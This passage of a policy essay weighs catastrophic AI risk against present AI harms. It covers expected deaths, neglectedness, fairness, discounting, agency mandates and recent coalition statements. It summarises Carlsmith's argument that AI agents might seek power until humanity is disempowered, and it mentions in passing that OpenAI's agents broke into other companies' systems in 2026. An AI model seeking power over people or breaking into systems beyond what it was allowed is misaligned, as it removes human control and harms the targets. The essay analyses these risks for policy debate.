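A catastrophic risk can also remain large when its probability is in doubt. Someone might think the 0.1% estimate has a one in ten chance of being right, and that the probability is otherwise 0.001%. They should then expect about 1,090 deaths a year from the catastrophe, slightly more than from the ordinary harm, but most of that total comes from an estimate they think is probably wrong. A single argument about that estimate can therefore change which harm ranks higher.

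In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against one such argument, by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's argument has six steps: (1) by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe agents will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive; (4) some dangerous agents will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. If each step has a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is about 1.6% (0.5⁶).

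Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals but doubts that AI agents would pursue it by any means. Money also helps with many goals, but few people rob banks to get it. A reader who found this persuasive and cut the probability of the power-seeking step from 50% to 5% would get a total probability of 0.16%. Thorstad concludes that such doubts may make work on immediate AI harms, poverty and climate change relatively more attractive.

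Thorstad's evidence includes GPT-4o's refusal when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a task, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, though those break-ins fell far short of an attempt to rule humanity. Thorstad's objection doesn't affect estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens, because a person supplies the motive in those cases.

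### The next $10 million

Knowing which harm is worse isn't enough to set a budget, because extra money may do very little to reduce that harm. The effect of the money depends on tractability, meaning how much of a problem extra effort can solve, and on neglect, because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the cheapest precautions. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Problem | Expected deaths a year | Share that another $10 million would prevent | Deaths prevented a year |
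|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm with a known remedy | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Catastrophe with no good remedy | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Catastrophe with a cheap precaution that nobody has tried | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

If the catastrophe has no good remedy, spending the money on the ordinary harm saves five times as many people, even though the catastrophe is ten times worse. An untried precaution against the catastrophe makes preventing it the better use of the money again. If companies that sell synthetic DNA had never checked their orders for dangerous sequences, for example, a simple check would stop many attackers. Once they all checked, the next $10 million spent on prevention would achieve less, and it might do more good if spent on the ordinary harm.

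This benchmark can justify a charity working on only one problem, because its budget is too small to fund all the good projects, but it rarely justifies the same choice for a whole country. Claims that a problem is neglected also go out of date. It was easier to claim that nobody funded work on extinction risk from AI before the Future of Life Institute received its gift of more than $600 million.

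The shares in the table are at least as hard to estimate as the probability of the catastrophe, since nobody can count the pandemics that a DNA check prevented. People who use this benchmark may therefore favour work on present harms, whose results are easier to see.

### Fairness to people harmed now

Adding up deaths ignores how the risk is distributed. Suppose the 1,000 people who die each year all come from a group of 100,000 who depend heavily on a chatbot, so each of them has a one-in-100 chance of dying each year. A 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths, spread evenly over eight billion people, gives each person about a one-in-800,000 chance of dying. The chatbot's users have by far the strongest individual complaint, even though the catastrophe has the higher expected death toll.

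People harmed by a product may have a claim against whoever is responsible. If a company profits from a product that it knows is killing customers, the government has a reason to act even if the same money would save more people elsewhere. Police investigate murders on much the same principle, without first asking whether the resources would save more lives if spent on road safety.

Taken strictly, this view has the awkward result that one person's large risk outweighs any number of smaller ones. Fairness also doesn't always favour prioritising present harms. Most of the 10 million people who might die in the catastrophe are already alive, and many live in countries with no say over what AI companies build. Like the chatbot's users, they haven't consented to the risk they face.

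### How much future people count

The calculations so far count only deaths in the near future. Some longtermists would also count everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born. If humanity could have 100 trillion descendants, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 expected lives, and so would count for more than a project certain to save 1,000 people today. Since almost any project might change the chance of extinction by that much, guesses about the distant future could outweigh every claim of people alive now.

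*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), an essay from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that good policymaking compares a measure with what would happen otherwise, and discounts future effects because they may never happen and because the money has other uses. According to the essay, longtermists set the discount rate at zero and let one worst case override everything else people want, such as education, good jobs and healthy ecosystems.

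Discounting is a weaker reason to set aside catastrophic risks than CEPS suggests. At 3% a year, 10,000 deaths in 200 years count as only 27 today, but 10,000 deaths in ten years count as about 7,400. Discounting can therefore make harms in the distant future negligible, but not a catastrophe that might happen within a decade. The expected toll already includes the chance that the harm never happens, so discounting for that chance would count it twice. It is also hard to say why a death should matter less merely because it comes later.

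The complaint about a single overriding goal is stronger. The longtermist reply that humanity needs to survive before it can have schools or ecosystems doesn't show that every tiny reduction in risk is worth any sacrifice. One response is to ignore extremely small probabilities so that they can't outweigh everything else. But people then have to choose a cut-off, and 10,000 separate risks that each fall below it could add up to a serious one.

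Some philosophers deny that adding happy people makes the world better. Thorstad mentions this as one reason someone might not regard a future without humanity as a catastrophe. But this view excludes only people not yet born, so it doesn't affect Scher and colleagues' case for a halt, which counts only people alive today.

### Narrow mandates and the gaps between them

Governments have practical reasons to give agencies narrow mandates, whatever they think about future people. An agency that employs virologists to test whether models help make pathogens can't easily reassign them to evaluate hiring software. A specialised agency is also easier to hold accountable, because the director of an office responsible for every harm from AI can neglect any one of them and point to work on the others. Narrow duties, such as reporting an incident within 15 days, are also easier to check.

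Narrowly focused agencies can miss harms that cross the boundaries between them. Suppose a new disease is spreading, and a popular chatbot tells feverish users that they needn't stay at home. A biosecurity agency watches for people making pathogens, but this disease arose naturally. A consumer agency handles misleading products, but has no epidemiologists and can't tell how many infections the advice caused. The health ministry understands the disease, but can't demand the company's records. All three could do their jobs properly while the chatbot made the outbreak worse.

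Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, fear that if the camps focused on short-term and long-term risks never engage with each other, everyone will avoid responsibility for managing those risks. They call this "organized irresponsibility", a phrase from the sociologist Ulrich Beck. Specialised agencies can produce the same result even when there is no hostility between them.

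A narrow mandate, like a narrow law, is easiest to defend when someone else can deal with what it leaves out. The case for Britain's decision to drop bias from its AI institute's remit therefore depends on how well the government's other programmes deal with bias. A government could also require agencies to pass on evidence of harms outside their own remits, and name one agency to lead when a harm falls between several. Specialists would spend some time on problems they didn't choose, but this would take much less effort than giving every agency every job.

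### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way for the two camps to cooperate without settling these disputes. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who can't agree on principles agree on a particular rule and leave their reasons aside. Stix and Maas think this makes sense when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as something achieved this way.

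People who worry about the present and people who worry about the distant future can support the same law for different reasons. Stix and Maas give the example of limits on AI-driven surveillance and manipulation. The first group wants to protect people's privacy and stop companies from steering their choices, while the second fears that one generation could use such tools to fix its values permanently. Stix and Maas suggest similar agreements on disinformation, military AI and what researchers should publish.

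Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that experts have less influence when they are divided. In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced debate about nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These cases are suggestive, but Stix and Maas chose them to support their argument, and the superpowers had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

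Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may break down suddenly because the parties haven't discussed its limits. It is a stopgap, and a quick deal on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also be too vague to commit anyone to anything. They therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests, and they don't want the camps to merge.

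### Sætra and Danaher's risk matrix

Sætra and Danaher think the two sides could discuss the risks themselves, using methods that companies already apply. They place AI risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate runaway AI that causes extinction as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as almost certain to occur but lower in overall impact. They also consider how much room there is for better control, which is close to tractability.

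Managers then choose whether to tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it or end the activity that causes it. They should act in proportion to the risk and consider all risks together. Sætra and Danaher compare this to a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about the company's long-term survival. A competent board would prepare for both.

The comparison makes politics look slightly better than it is, because a board has one company to protect and one budget to divide, while the AI camps share neither. The matrix is also too coarse for the hardest cases. Annual chances of 0.1% and 0.01% would probably both be rated "low", yet the difference between them determined the ranking in the earlier example.

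Sætra and Danaher accept that some critics would refuse to take part. They quote Emily Bender's view that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and they note that some critics see choosing which risks to measure as itself political. They respond by distinguishing the size of a risk from the political effects of talking about it. A critic could then accept that extinction belongs on the matrix and still argue that ministers should spend less time discussing it.

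### The superintelligence statement

Recent coalitions partly test both proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Its introduction mentions the loss of jobs and civil liberties as well as national security risks and human extinction. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

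Supporters of the call for a prohibition didn't need to agree on their reasons or fill in a risk matrix before signing. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the chance of extinction and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt on AI that grooms children. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes former Irish president Mary Robinson on dignity and justice. This is close to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind.

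But the statement did more to unite the political left and right than to unite the two AI camps. None of the signatories Hardin highlights is a leading researcher on algorithmic bias. Futurism's *Steves Unite* objected that the statement overlooked existing chatbots and image tools, which spread misinformation, produce illegal pornography and contribute to mental health crises.

The statement is also vague. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the policy writer Dean Ball argued that any way of enforcing it "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcement would need a global body with enormous power. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to restrict.

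Tegmark is right that a demand can come before a detailed law, but the signatories may stop agreeing once the details are set. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty specifies one version of a ban, with monitored chips and checks on researchers, and nobody knows how many of the signatories would accept it. Mustafa Suleyman's case suggests how loose such commitments can be. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was not listed on the October statement when Futurism reported on it. His name is on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which also calls for a ban on superintelligence and, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), contains 34 principles. He may sincerely support all of them, but as the head of an AI division he would probably be slower to sign a limit on chips.

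### The campaign against preemption

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations signed a much more definite letter to the US Senate (ARI, 2026). The others included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports, the children's technology campaign group Common Sense Media, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that would let states pass stricter laws.

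The letter is largely specific, asking for policies that a senator could write into a bill. The groups may have wanted them for different reasons. An independent audit appeals to people who fear a loss of control, while keeping state laws also protects rules on children and consumers. But the letter mostly gives the safety camp's reasons, warning of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". It says that whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots "deserve Congress's attention", but leaves them out of its minimum demands. It doesn't mention discrimination or jobs.

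The White House had already shown how a deal might split such a coalition. In June, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) described a package that would block state AI laws for three years in return for Congress passing the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorised digital copies of people. A group that cared only about children might reasonably have taken the deal, and groups worried about engineered viruses or biased hiring would then have lost the state laws they relied on.

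Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies still signed the September letter, which suggests that the agreement wasn't as brittle as Stix and Maas feared. This is weak evidence, because signing a letter is easy and nobody has yet had to vote on the trade. Also, days before the letter, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators still disagreed over how far a safety bill should go.

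Setting reasons aside stops working when the groups face an offer like the one in June. If senators promised a strict law on children's chatbots in exchange for dropping compulsory audits, the groups would have to estimate how many children the law would protect and how much the audits would reduce the chance of a disaster, and decide whether children already in danger should come first. They could lay out the estimates with a method like Sætra and Danaher's, but they would still have to choose a benchmark.
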